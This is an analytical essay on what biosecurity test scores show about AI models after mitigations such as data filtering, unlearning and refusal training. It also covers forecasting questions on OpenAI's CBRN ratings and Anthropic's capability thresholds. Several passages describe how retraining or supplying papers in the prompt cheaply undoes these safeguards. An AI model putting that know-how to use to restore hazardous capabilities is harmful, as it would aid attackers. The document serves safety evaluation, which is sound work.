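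In the researchers' tests, retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text with no hazardous content quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. A customer could undo it by accident while adapting a model to harmless work. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology, covering about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), over ten times as much as the other safeguards had withstood.

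That is only about 0.06% of the text the model originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cite the same 10,000 steps as the most it takes to recover the lost performance, and estimate the cost at under $100. The two groups don't really disagree about the experiment. The filter is very durable compared with unlearning, but still cheap to undo for someone who has a suitable dataset and knows how to train a model. The dataset and the skill are probably bigger obstacles than the money.

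Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, leaving out viral proteins. This filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at other tasks. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80 for the largest model. Most of the original loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none, so the average score made the filter seem to work more broadly than it did.

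A low score after data removal can also mislead because the model may still be able to use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary, even though they had lacked the facts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but none of the researchers' defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

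O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an attacker can find the right paper, the model may not add much, because the attacker could just read it. That is a good answer when the hard part is finding a fact, but it's less convincing when the hard part is understanding the paper or applying it to a problem, which is where a beginner would most want help. A low score on questions asked without reference material doesn't show which of these a model could help with.

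O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's list of terms from the papers that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning, which are closely related to the WMDP questions. The filter was therefore especially likely to lower the WMDP score, and hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover may have survived. Several leading developers say they filter their training data too, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a low score from one of these developers' models reflects missing knowledge or just refusals.

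*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that when whole documents are filtered, a loose filter leaves dangerous material in and a strict one removes useful science. Its method instead confines the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that can later be deleted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. It also gave far worse written answers to medical questions, which makes the low exam scores more believable. On medical text, it performed like an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed.

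### Low scores that last

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU. Their RMU model initially performed much worse on medical text than the filtered models, so it appeared to have the least medical knowledge. But to match an unfiltered model, it needed only a thirteenth as much retraining as the model trained without medical words and phrases.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found an even clearer mismatch. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, but periodically gave the model some of those documents and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting them. The table compares this with other methods in models of about 1 billion parameters. The middle column shows the increase in loss on medical questions, where a higher loss means the model assigns lower probability to the right answers. The last column shows how much retraining the model needed to predict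 medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

| Method | Increase in medical loss | Retraining needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 |

RMU increased loss the most, but undoing it took about a fourteenth as much retraining as undoing training-time suppression. Someone choosing a mitigation by its effect on the test would have picked RMU.

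Suppression during training is still far from permanent. Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of these models' training text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining, the suppressed model ended up no worse at medical questions than the one trained without medical words and phrases. These token counts aren't directly comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, because predicting medical text is a different task from answering questions about hazardous biology, and probably easier to relearn.

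Even so, both comparisons between RMU and other methods suggest that how far a mitigation lowers a score is a poor predictor of how long the score will stay low. An evaluator worried about people who have the model's weights therefore has to measure durability separately. The table below lists what a low score shows after each mitigation and what else would make it more convincing.

| Mitigation | What a low score shows | Attacker and access it applies to | Further result that would strengthen it |
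|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines these questions but keeps the knowledge | People who ask plainly through a company's service | A low score from a version trained not to refuse |
| Filters | The filter blocks these questions, and the model keeps the knowledge | Users of the service who can't get past the filter; nobody with the weights | A low score with the filter off, or failed attempts by skilled testers to evade it |
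| Steering at run time | The system recognised these questions and spoiled the answers, and the weights keep the knowledge | Users of the service whose questions set off the steering; nobody with the weights | Low scores on reworded and disguised questions |
| Unlearning | The model can't readily use the knowledge, but may regain it quickly | Users of the service; people with the weights only if the effect survives retraining | Poor written answers, no sign of recognition in internal activity, and a score that stays low after retraining |
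| Removal of training data | The model probably never learned much of the tested material | Users of the service, and people with the weights who lack the data or skill to retrain it; not people who can supply the missing facts | A published account of what the developer removed, and low scores after long retraining and with relevant papers in the prompt |

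## How forecasting questions use the scores

Anyone writing a forecasting question about dangerous AI has to decide in advance what evidence will settle it, including whether to use a model's results from before or after mitigation. Forecasters then estimate the probability of YES. After the deadline, someone answers the question using its resolution criteria, the written conditions for YES and NO. If those criteria are loose, the forecasters and the person resolving the question can interpret it differently, as may have happened in a 2025 survey about AI.

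### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest worked with the forecasting group AI Futures Project to collect predictions for the coming year from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would report a system by the end of 2025 "as having a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

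"Score" here means a rating under the safety framework OpenAI published in 2023, which rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas of risk. Epoch AI's review of the survey's results quotes the definition of High on CBRN. A model qualified if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it helped enough that anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, could create a CBRN threat. The rating is therefore OpenAI's judgement about uplift, and hazardous-knowledge scores are only part of the evidence for it.

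The question resolves on the pre-mitigation rating, so any refusal training or filters that OpenAI adds can't turn a YES into a NO. A question about the version customers use could resolve NO even if the underlying model could help a biology student make a pathogen.

The question's use of the pre-mitigation rating makes a large difference for released models. Binksmith and colleagues explain that a model rated High before mitigation should have measures to reduce the risk by the time OpenAI releases it. If the question had used the post-mitigation rating, it could have resolved NO just because OpenAI followed its own policy.

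One report about one model is enough for the question to resolve YES, even if a later model gets a lower rating. It resolves NO only if the whole year passes without such a report.

The median forecast was a 30% chance of a YES, which required a model to have the ability and OpenAI to recognise it and publish the rating in time. Forecasters could therefore have put the chance of a dangerous model higher than 30%. For example, someone who gave the ability a 50% chance, recognition 75% and timely publication 80% would forecast 30% for a YES. Epoch AI suspects that respondents overrated OpenAI's incentive to underreport, which would have lowered their forecasts regardless of how capable they expected the models to be.

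### The resolution

The survey question resolved YES, but in May 2025 its organisers, Binksmith and colleagues, expected it to resolve AMBIGUOUS. OpenAI had replaced its framework in April, and the new version had a category for biological and chemical capabilities instead of CBRN. They also noted that OpenAI's newest models at the time, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in the new category.

Epoch AI's review nevertheless lists the final answer as YES. The only reason it gives is that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, "seems to have met this bar", meaning that it could significantly help non-experts. But the question was about what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI could leave out a model that met the bar or report a High rating for one that did not.

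The difference matters because OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High in biology and chemistry since mid-2025 as a precaution, without definite proof that they met the definition. Epoch AI doesn't explain whether a precautionary classification counted, and refers readers to the survey's website for the reasoning behind each resolution. The question may have resolved YES because the organisers accepted "treated as High" as a reported rating, or because they judged for themselves that GPT-5.2 had the ability. The first seems more likely, since it rests on something OpenAI reported.

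On a strict reading, AMBIGUOUS was probably still the better answer, because OpenAI no longer rated CBRN as a single category, and treating a model as High is a weaker statement than finding that it is High. But there is a reasonable case for YES. Forecasters mostly wanted to know whether OpenAI would come to regard a model as this dangerous before counting its safeguards, and a change of category names shouldn't void a year of predictions.

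Lifland made the resolution decisions, and he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. This is a sensible way to limit a conflict of interest, but it can't make up for unclear resolution criteria.

How the organisers read "reported" could change a forecast's grade or leave it ungraded. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast gets 0.49 if the answer is YES and 0.09 if it is NO, while a forecast on an AMBIGUOUS question normally gets no grade.

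The resolution is weak evidence for Epoch AI's conclusion that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. If it rested on a precautionary classification, it shows only that OpenAI was unwilling to rule out such help. The Active Site trial had found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025, but GPT-5.2 is newer, so the trial doesn't show that the forecasters were right either. One YES also hardly shows that 30% was too low, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

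### The copy on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus also hosted a copy of the question, contributed by the survey's community. *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) opened on December 4, 2024 and was due to resolve on January 1, 2026. In July 2025, nine forecasters together gave YES a 40% chance. In July 2026, half a year after the resolution date, Metaculus still showed a forecast of 10% and no resolution.

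The delay affected this question in particular. Metaculus had resolved the matching questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy as YES. Those two were easy to settle because OpenAI had given models the necessary Medium ratings before replacing its framework.

The fall from 40% to 10% is odd, because OpenAI began its precautionary classifications during the same period. Perhaps the remaining forecasters thought that "treated as High" would not count. They may also have been following the organisers' announcement in May, or not paying much attention. So few people were involved that the number should be given little weight. A 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the answer is YES and 0.01 if it is NO, so people who agreed on every fact about OpenAI's models could get very different scores because they disagreed about whether "treated as High" counts.

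### What NO means

If the CBRN question had resolved NO, it would have meant only that OpenAI had not reported a High rating by December 31, 2025. The models might have been harmless, but OpenAI might also have tested them badly, or found the danger in December and reported it in January.

The survey's question on persuasion shows that the absence of a YES can be weak evidence of low capability. Forecasters gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would report a High rating for its models' ability to persuade people. OpenAI then stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, so the organisers left the question unresolved. If they had been forced to choose YES or NO, the literal answer would have been NO, even if OpenAI's models had become extremely persuasive.

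A NO should be more reassuring when the company was more likely to report a dangerous model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a company will build a dangerous model this year. If it does, there is a 60% chance that it will report a High rating by the deadline. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that it will report a High rating anyway, as a precaution. A NO then lowers the chance that a dangerous model exists from 30% to 16%, and a YES raises it to 72%.

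Now suppose the company would report a dangerous model only 20% of the time. A NO then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 28%. A YES is also weaker evidence, raising the chance to 46%, because more than half of the High ratings would be precautions about harmless models.

A statement that a model fell short of High is better evidence than no statement. OpenAI's statement about o3 and o4-mini showed that it had tested the models and judged them to be below High. OpenAI also warned that it had found the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A forecaster who recorded this as NO would lose both the reassurance that the models had been tested and judged below High and the warning about what they could do.

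### Forecasts that depend on a test score

Forecasters can also estimate how much a high score should worry people. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to do this. In the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the event they were forecasting is a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

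The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, but said it would be 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT. This was one of 13 possible advances in AI that the experts considered. The generalists gave similar answers.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect models to cross the threshold until after 2030. After seeing the forecasts, the researchers gave the test to teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had already crossed it. Comparing a model with teams sets a higher bar than comparing it with individuals. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* made the individual comparison and found that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

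The fivefold rise can't be attributed to the score alone. The forecasts in the institute's chart assumed that a model achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026, several years earlier than most of the experts expected. An expert who imagined this would also have imagined much faster AI progress in general, which could increase the risk in ways VCT doesn't measure.

The same forecasts also limit how reassuring a failure on VCT could have been. Treat the medians as one person's beliefs, and call the probability that a model would match the team *q*. The law of total expectation requires that

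0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*,

where *r* is the risk if no model matches the team. If *q* was 5%, then *r* is about 0.24%. Someone who thought a high score unlikely would have been greatly alarmed by one but barely reassured by its absence.

After o3's result became known, an expert who had given these answers should have moved most of the way to 1.5%, or explained why the score mattered less than they had thought. Later in 2025, the institute surveyed 77 other forecasters for a study of the Active Site trial, and their median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The newer question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. This evidence is indirect, since these were different people and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, forecasters seem to have found the high score more alarming when it was hypothetical than after a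 model had achieved it.

### Safeguards as a separate condition

The institute first asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus, which raised their median estimate of the risk to 1.25%. It then asked them to imagine the same scenario with safeguards added, in which AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the weights private, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The median fell to 0.4%.

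A question based on a post-mitigation score would combine the model's ability with its safeguards, so a forecaster told that a model scored low could not tell whether it lacked the ability or was well protected. The institute's version keeps the ability the same and changes only the safeguards, so the forecast also shows how much risk there would be if the safeguards failed.

The fall to 0.4% doesn't show how much safeguards on the model would achieve alone, because the scenario also included DNA screening. The institute also tied the safeguards to success at making influenza rather than to the VCT result, so their effect can't be subtracted from the 1.5%.

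The VCT condition, as the Forecasting Research Institute summarises it, specifies the test and the team to beat, but not whether the model is tested with its safety mitigations in place. A careful reader would probably assume that any version of a model could satisfy it. But if only the version on sale counted, a developer could have kept the condition from being met by training the model to refuse virology questions, without reducing the danger from stolen weights. The omission mattered little for o3, which passed, but it would matter much more for a model that scored low.

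Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, avoids this gap by estimating the risk "absent further mitigations". His estimate is conditional on AI meeting a two-part threshold. A randomised trial must find that AI enables an additional 10% of science and technology graduates to make a virus like influenza, and AI must help to produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

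Righetti estimates that if both happened, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five leading forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The uncertainty is enormous, but readers know what the trial would have to find and that the estimate doesn't assume new safeguards.

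Forecasts can also use the whole range of results instead of one threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes asking experts to assign different values to each step of a harmful scenario for several levels of AI ability. A weaker result then lowers the risk estimate, as conservation of evidence requires. But the one-sided rule's warning still applies if the weaker result came from a model with its mitigations on.

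### How forecasters took a null result

The institute's later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, shows how people respond when a result is less alarming than they expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI.

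The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but even they expected AI to double the success rate.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 took a second survey after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

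Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what they would think if the trial were repeated with newer models and found more uplift. This table shows the forecasters' answers next to those from the earlier study.

| Result | Who answered | Median risk in 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top team on VCT (imagined when asked) | 46 experts | 0.3% → 1.5% | × 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza (imagined) | The same experts | 0.3% → 1.25% | × 4.2 |
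| No significant uplift in the laboratory trial (real) | 65 forecasters | 0.3% → 0.2% | ÷ 1.5 |
| 25% succeed with AI and 5% without (imagined) | Forecasters in the trial study | 0.3% → 0.7% | × 2.3 |
| Half of participants succeed (imagined) | Forecasters in the trial study | 0.3% → 1.3% | × 4.3 |

At such low probabilities, the numbers in the last column are nearly the same as likelihood ratios. The null result divided the estimated risk by 1.5, and a fivefold uplift would have multiplied it by about 2.3. It would therefore take roughly two such null results to cancel one finding of fivefold uplift. This mild asymmetry is reasonable because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

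A fall of a third may even be a strong reaction, because the forecast covers accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and a trial of chatbots has little bearing on whether a virus escapes from a professional laboratory. But some of the fall may have come from the forecasters seeing one another's predictions before the second survey, which brought their views closer together.

The fall in the typical forecast was also small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. The trial was the most direct evidence available, but it changed the typical forecast much less than one would hope.

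It's strange that matching virologists on a written test raised forecasters' median more than a fivefold gain in a laboratory would. The two groups of forecasters differed, and the VCT condition implied surprisingly fast progress, which probably explains some of the gap. The later group also considered a case in which three quarters of people with AI still failed. But if the difference is real, forecasters gave a hazardous-knowledge score too much weight as evidence of uplift.

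None of these reactions shows how people treat a low knowledge score after mitigation. The Active Site participants used models without safety filters, so a null result could not have come from a filter hiding the models' knowledge. It is therefore consistent to lower a forecast after the trial and still refuse to treat a low post-mitigation score as proof of safety.

Most forecasters didn't think the null result would last. After learning of it, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

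### Writing a better question

The survey for 2026 lists "uplift" among its topics, probably meaning how much AI speeds up programming and research rather than how much it helps attackers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), for example, "coding uplift" is the increase in speed from AI assistance, with a median estimate of twofold. The survey's uplift forecasts therefore probably don't cover biological risk.

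Another of the 2026 questions addresses one problem with the CBRN question. It concerns how quickly the length of tasks that AI models can complete is doubling, as measured by METR. The version on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, includes a rule that if METR replaces its set of tasks, a clear successor of comparable difficulty will be used instead. If the CBRN question had included a similar rule for a new safety framework, the organisers would not have had to choose between AMBIGUOUS and YES after the fact.

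A question about a hazardous-knowledge score needs several more rules. Consider this one, invented for illustration:

*Will an OpenAI model score 75% or more on the Virology Capabilities Test by December 31, 2027?*

A forecasting question about an OpenAI model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) can be ambiguous even if it specifies a number and a date. VCT exists in an original and a revised version, and some evaluators use only the questions without images. OpenAI may have one version of the model that refuses virology questions and another that answers them. The score could come from one attempt or the best of twenty. If nobody runs the test, the question resolves NO, and a reader a year later might take that as evidence of safety.

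A better version would be:

*By December 31, 2027, will OpenAI or SecureBio publish a score of 75% or more on the Virology Capabilities Test for a model that OpenAI releases in 2027, tested without its safeguards?*

It would have three possible answers: YES, TESTED BELOW 75%, and NO QUALIFYING TEST. The resolution criteria would be:

1. The test is the July 2026 revision, with all 279 questions. If SecureBio replaces it, the new test counts only if SecureBio publishes the score on it that is equivalent to 75%.
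2. The model is any general-purpose model that OpenAI first offers to the public in 2027. The published result must identify the version tested and confirm that it comes from the same underlying model as the released one.
3. Filters are off, and the version tested has no training to refuse. If OpenAI used unlearning, testers use the version from before it. If OpenAI left dangerous material out of the training data, there is no earlier version to test, so the model counts as trained.
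4. Testers use the model's highest reasoning setting without internet access, and average at least three full runs with one answer per question. They check that the marking software reads the answers correctly. If several qualifying results exist, the highest one counts.
5. A score of 75% or more also means YES if the safeguards were on or the testers made less effort than rule 4 requires. A lower score under those conditions doesn't count as a qualifying test.
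6. If nobody publishes a qualifying result by the deadline, the answer is NO QUALIFYING TEST.

The fifth rule builds the one-sided treatment of scores into the question. A high score counts even if the safeguards were on, but a low score with them on doesn't. A score that depends on extra help, such as internet access or picking the best of many attempts, can't produce a YES.

Separating the answers also makes the forecast more useful. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will publish a qualifying test, and a 50% chance that the model reaches 75% if they do. The forecast is then 30% for YES, 30% for TESTED BELOW 75% and 40% for NO QUALIFYING TEST. Under the flawed wording, the same person might have said 30%, and readers could not have known that more than half of the remaining 70% was the chance of no qualifying test.

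The repair doesn't solve every problem. OpenAI could choose to publish only low scores, which would make TESTED BELOW 75% look more common than it is. SecureBio helps by running models through one standard procedure, but it still needs the developer to provide a version without safeguards. A platform that accepts only YES or NO would have to cancel the question if nobody publishes a score, so forecasters might put little work into it.

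If a question asks how a company will rate a model, the criteria should also specify whether a precautionary rating counts. It would be better to ask separately whether OpenAI will apply the safeguards it reserves for High models and whether it will state that its evidence shows a model meets the definition of High. In 2025 a forecaster could reasonably have given these very different probabilities.

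Even with the repaired question, nobody should treat the answer TESTED BELOW 75% as proof that a model is safe. A model that scored 74% would get that answer despite scoring more than three times as high as the average expert virologist.

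## How developers' safety frameworks use the scores

The forecasting questions about OpenAI depended on how the company would rate its own models. Developers make such ratings under a safety framework, a published policy in which a company says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Most contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards.

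A capability threshold describes what a model could help someone do, such as make a known biological weapon, while a test only produces a score. The developer has to decide which scores suggest that a model has reached the threshold, whether a low score is enough to stop testing, and whether to test with mitigations on or off.

### Tests that rule a danger in or out

Anthropic used two score thresholds for some of its tests of the Claude 4 models in 2025. It treated a score below the rule-out threshold as a sign that the model lacked the dangerous ability, and a score above the rule-in threshold as a sign that the model had it. A score in between meant that more testing was needed. On two long virology tasks, the thresholds were 50% and 80%.

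A test might need both a low and a high cutoff, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 2% of dangerous models score below 50%, 38% score in the middle and 60% score above 80%. For harmless models, the figures are 60%, 35% and 5%. If a model starts with a 30% chance of being dangerous, a score below 50% cuts that chance to about 1%, and a score above 80% raises it to about 84%. A score in the middle leaves it at about 32%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing and needs a different test.

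As in medicine, many tests are good for either detecting a danger or ruling it out, but not both. Anthropic used a set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio only to rule danger out. It expected that a model with a low score couldn't help design new weapons, but it didn't know what score would show that a model could. It treated a score no higher than the previous model's as weak evidence of safety. The previous model had already averaged 41%, and SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score around 10%. Anthropic acknowledged that, with this approach, a series of small improvements could carry models past an important threshold without any one of them looking alarming.

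### The Claude Opus 4 decision

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that its policy required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Under this policy, a model without a high score still needs the protections unless it has a convincing low score.

The protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included both filters to block help with biological weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

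Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 met this description. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that the model's clearly better results meant it "could not rule out the need" for the protections. It kept the cheaper model released alongside it, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older, weaker set. The main results were:

| Test | Rule-out level | Level of concern | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
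|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon plans by people with AI, compared with people using only the internet | 2.8 times as good or less | 5 times as good or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | None given | Better than experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
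| VCT | None given | 22.1%, the expert average | Above | Above |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was below 2.8, the level up to which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. Anthropic still judged it too close to clear the model. This was sensible because each group had only 8 to 10 people. If the 13-point spread that Anthropic reports for both groups' scores is a standard deviation, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6. (Anthropic also gave an alternative level of concern, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means an average plan score of 80%, participants could have reached it, unlike the fivefold gain that Ho and Berg criticised.)

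Opus 4's low score on the 33 weapons questions didn't show that it was safe either. Both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors, which had beaten the experts on 18 questions, but Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand. The low score might have been more persuasive if the other evidence had agreed with it.

In practice, Anthropic also didn't treat a high hazardous-knowledge score as sufficient to trigger ASL-3. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already passed the expert average on the VCT, and Anthropic had released it without the stronger protections. By 2025 Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish the models that mattered.

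Anthropic seems to have been less strict with Sonnet 4. Both of the model's virology scores were in the middle zone, but Anthropic described it as below the rule-in level, a much weaker claim than saying the tests had ruled out the danger. Anthropic had other evidence, including experts who found Sonnet 4 clearly less capable than Opus 4. But the planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. If Anthropic had taken its own middle zone seriously, it would have finished the extra testing before clearing the model.

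Anthropic got all these results when it was trying to test its models without their safeguards. It used versions trained only to be helpful where it had them, and it gave models search tools for the knowledge tests. On the first virology task, however, the finished models did better than the versions without safeguards, so removing safeguards does not always produce the highest score a tester can get. The safest practice is to test several versions and keep the highest score, as Anthropic did on the second task.

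Anthropic had reasons besides the test results for protecting Opus 4. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that the protections were necessary. It wanted to have them working before it needed them, and to learn from using them. The Opus 4 decision is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to act without proof of danger, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have acted on the scores alone.

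Anthropic also said that it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That would be compatible with the one-sided rule if the finding came from tests with the protections off. If the model gave no dangerous answers with the protections on, that could be because they were working, which would not be a reason to remove them.

Anthropic did use low scores to help rule out the need for ASL-4, its next level of protection, for Opus 4. Its main concern at that level was that a model could help experts develop new weapons. All the models it tested scored below the rule-out level on four of six computational biology tasks. A biosecurity expert who worked with versions without safeguards also found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was far below the ASL-4 threshold. This fits the use of low scores that Bowen and colleagues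 defend, because the results came from models without safeguards and from several kinds of test.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, giving a "zone of ambiguity" as one of the reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from them was low. But passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

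This is close to what sceptics of high scores had argued, and it came from a company that had acted on such scores. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The ambiguity made this harder. Anthropic could still add its own safeguards as a precaution, but "we can't rule it out" was a poor argument for asking others to do the same.

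The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no preset scores for biological and chemical weapons. It has two capability thresholds, which Anthropic's reports on individual models call CB-1 and CB-2:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
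- CB-2 covers novel weapons, with possible consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic assesses what a model can do separately from whether it is safe to release. For CB-1 models, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that every developer of such models make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. The argument would probably need evidence that jailbreaks can't reliably bypass the safeguards.

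A low post-mitigation score would therefore be a small part of the case for releasing a CB-1 model. The developer would mostly need to show what happened when skilled people tried to raise the score. This fits the one-sided rule well, although Anthropic doesn't state it.

Anthropic began to move away from preset scores in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off safeguards too early. Without preset scores, outsiders have less to hold the company to. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's, and would prefer third parties to judge. It also says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't.

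### Mythos 5.1 and the judgement on novel weapons

Anthropic's conclusions about known weapons became firmer over the following months. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1, and it then treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

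In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. The *System Card* (2026) for the two again concluded that the model had CB-1 abilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

The CB-2 judgement is a clearance, because Anthropic accepted it as sufficient ground for not treating the model as able to replace rare specialists. It doesn't break the one-sided rule, since Anthropic's aim was to measure what the model could do without the public version's safeguards. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. It also has a separate version trained only to be helpful, so "pre-mitigation" is again a matter of degree.)

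Two automated tests were relevant to CB-2. In one, the model designed RNA sequences, and in the other it predicted how well altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would package DNA. But Anthropic relied mostly on people who worked with the model and judged its advice. They found that it lacked the strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance that a leading specialist would provide.

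Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

Their main concern was the small number of experts. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Suppose that a model can replace a rare specialist, but only one expert session in five reveals this. Three experts would all miss it 51% of the time, and ten would all miss it 11% of the time. If a model without the ability never impresses anyone, three unimpressed experts would lower a 30% chance of danger to about 18%, and ten would lower it to about 4%. The real experts worked in more depth than this calculation suggests, but they may share blind spots.

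The reviewers also suspected poor elicitation in the RNA test, because they estimate that people received two to ten times more resources than the model. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. Human participants were to spend no more than two to three hours on the test. The reviewers estimate that a scientist in this field costs $150 to $250 an hour, so the human time alone was worth $300 to $750.

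A well-funded attacker would spend far more than $50 if it helped, so whether the model's score was still rising when it ran out of tokens matters more than whether spending was equal. The reviewers ask Anthropic to publish this information, which seems easy to provide.

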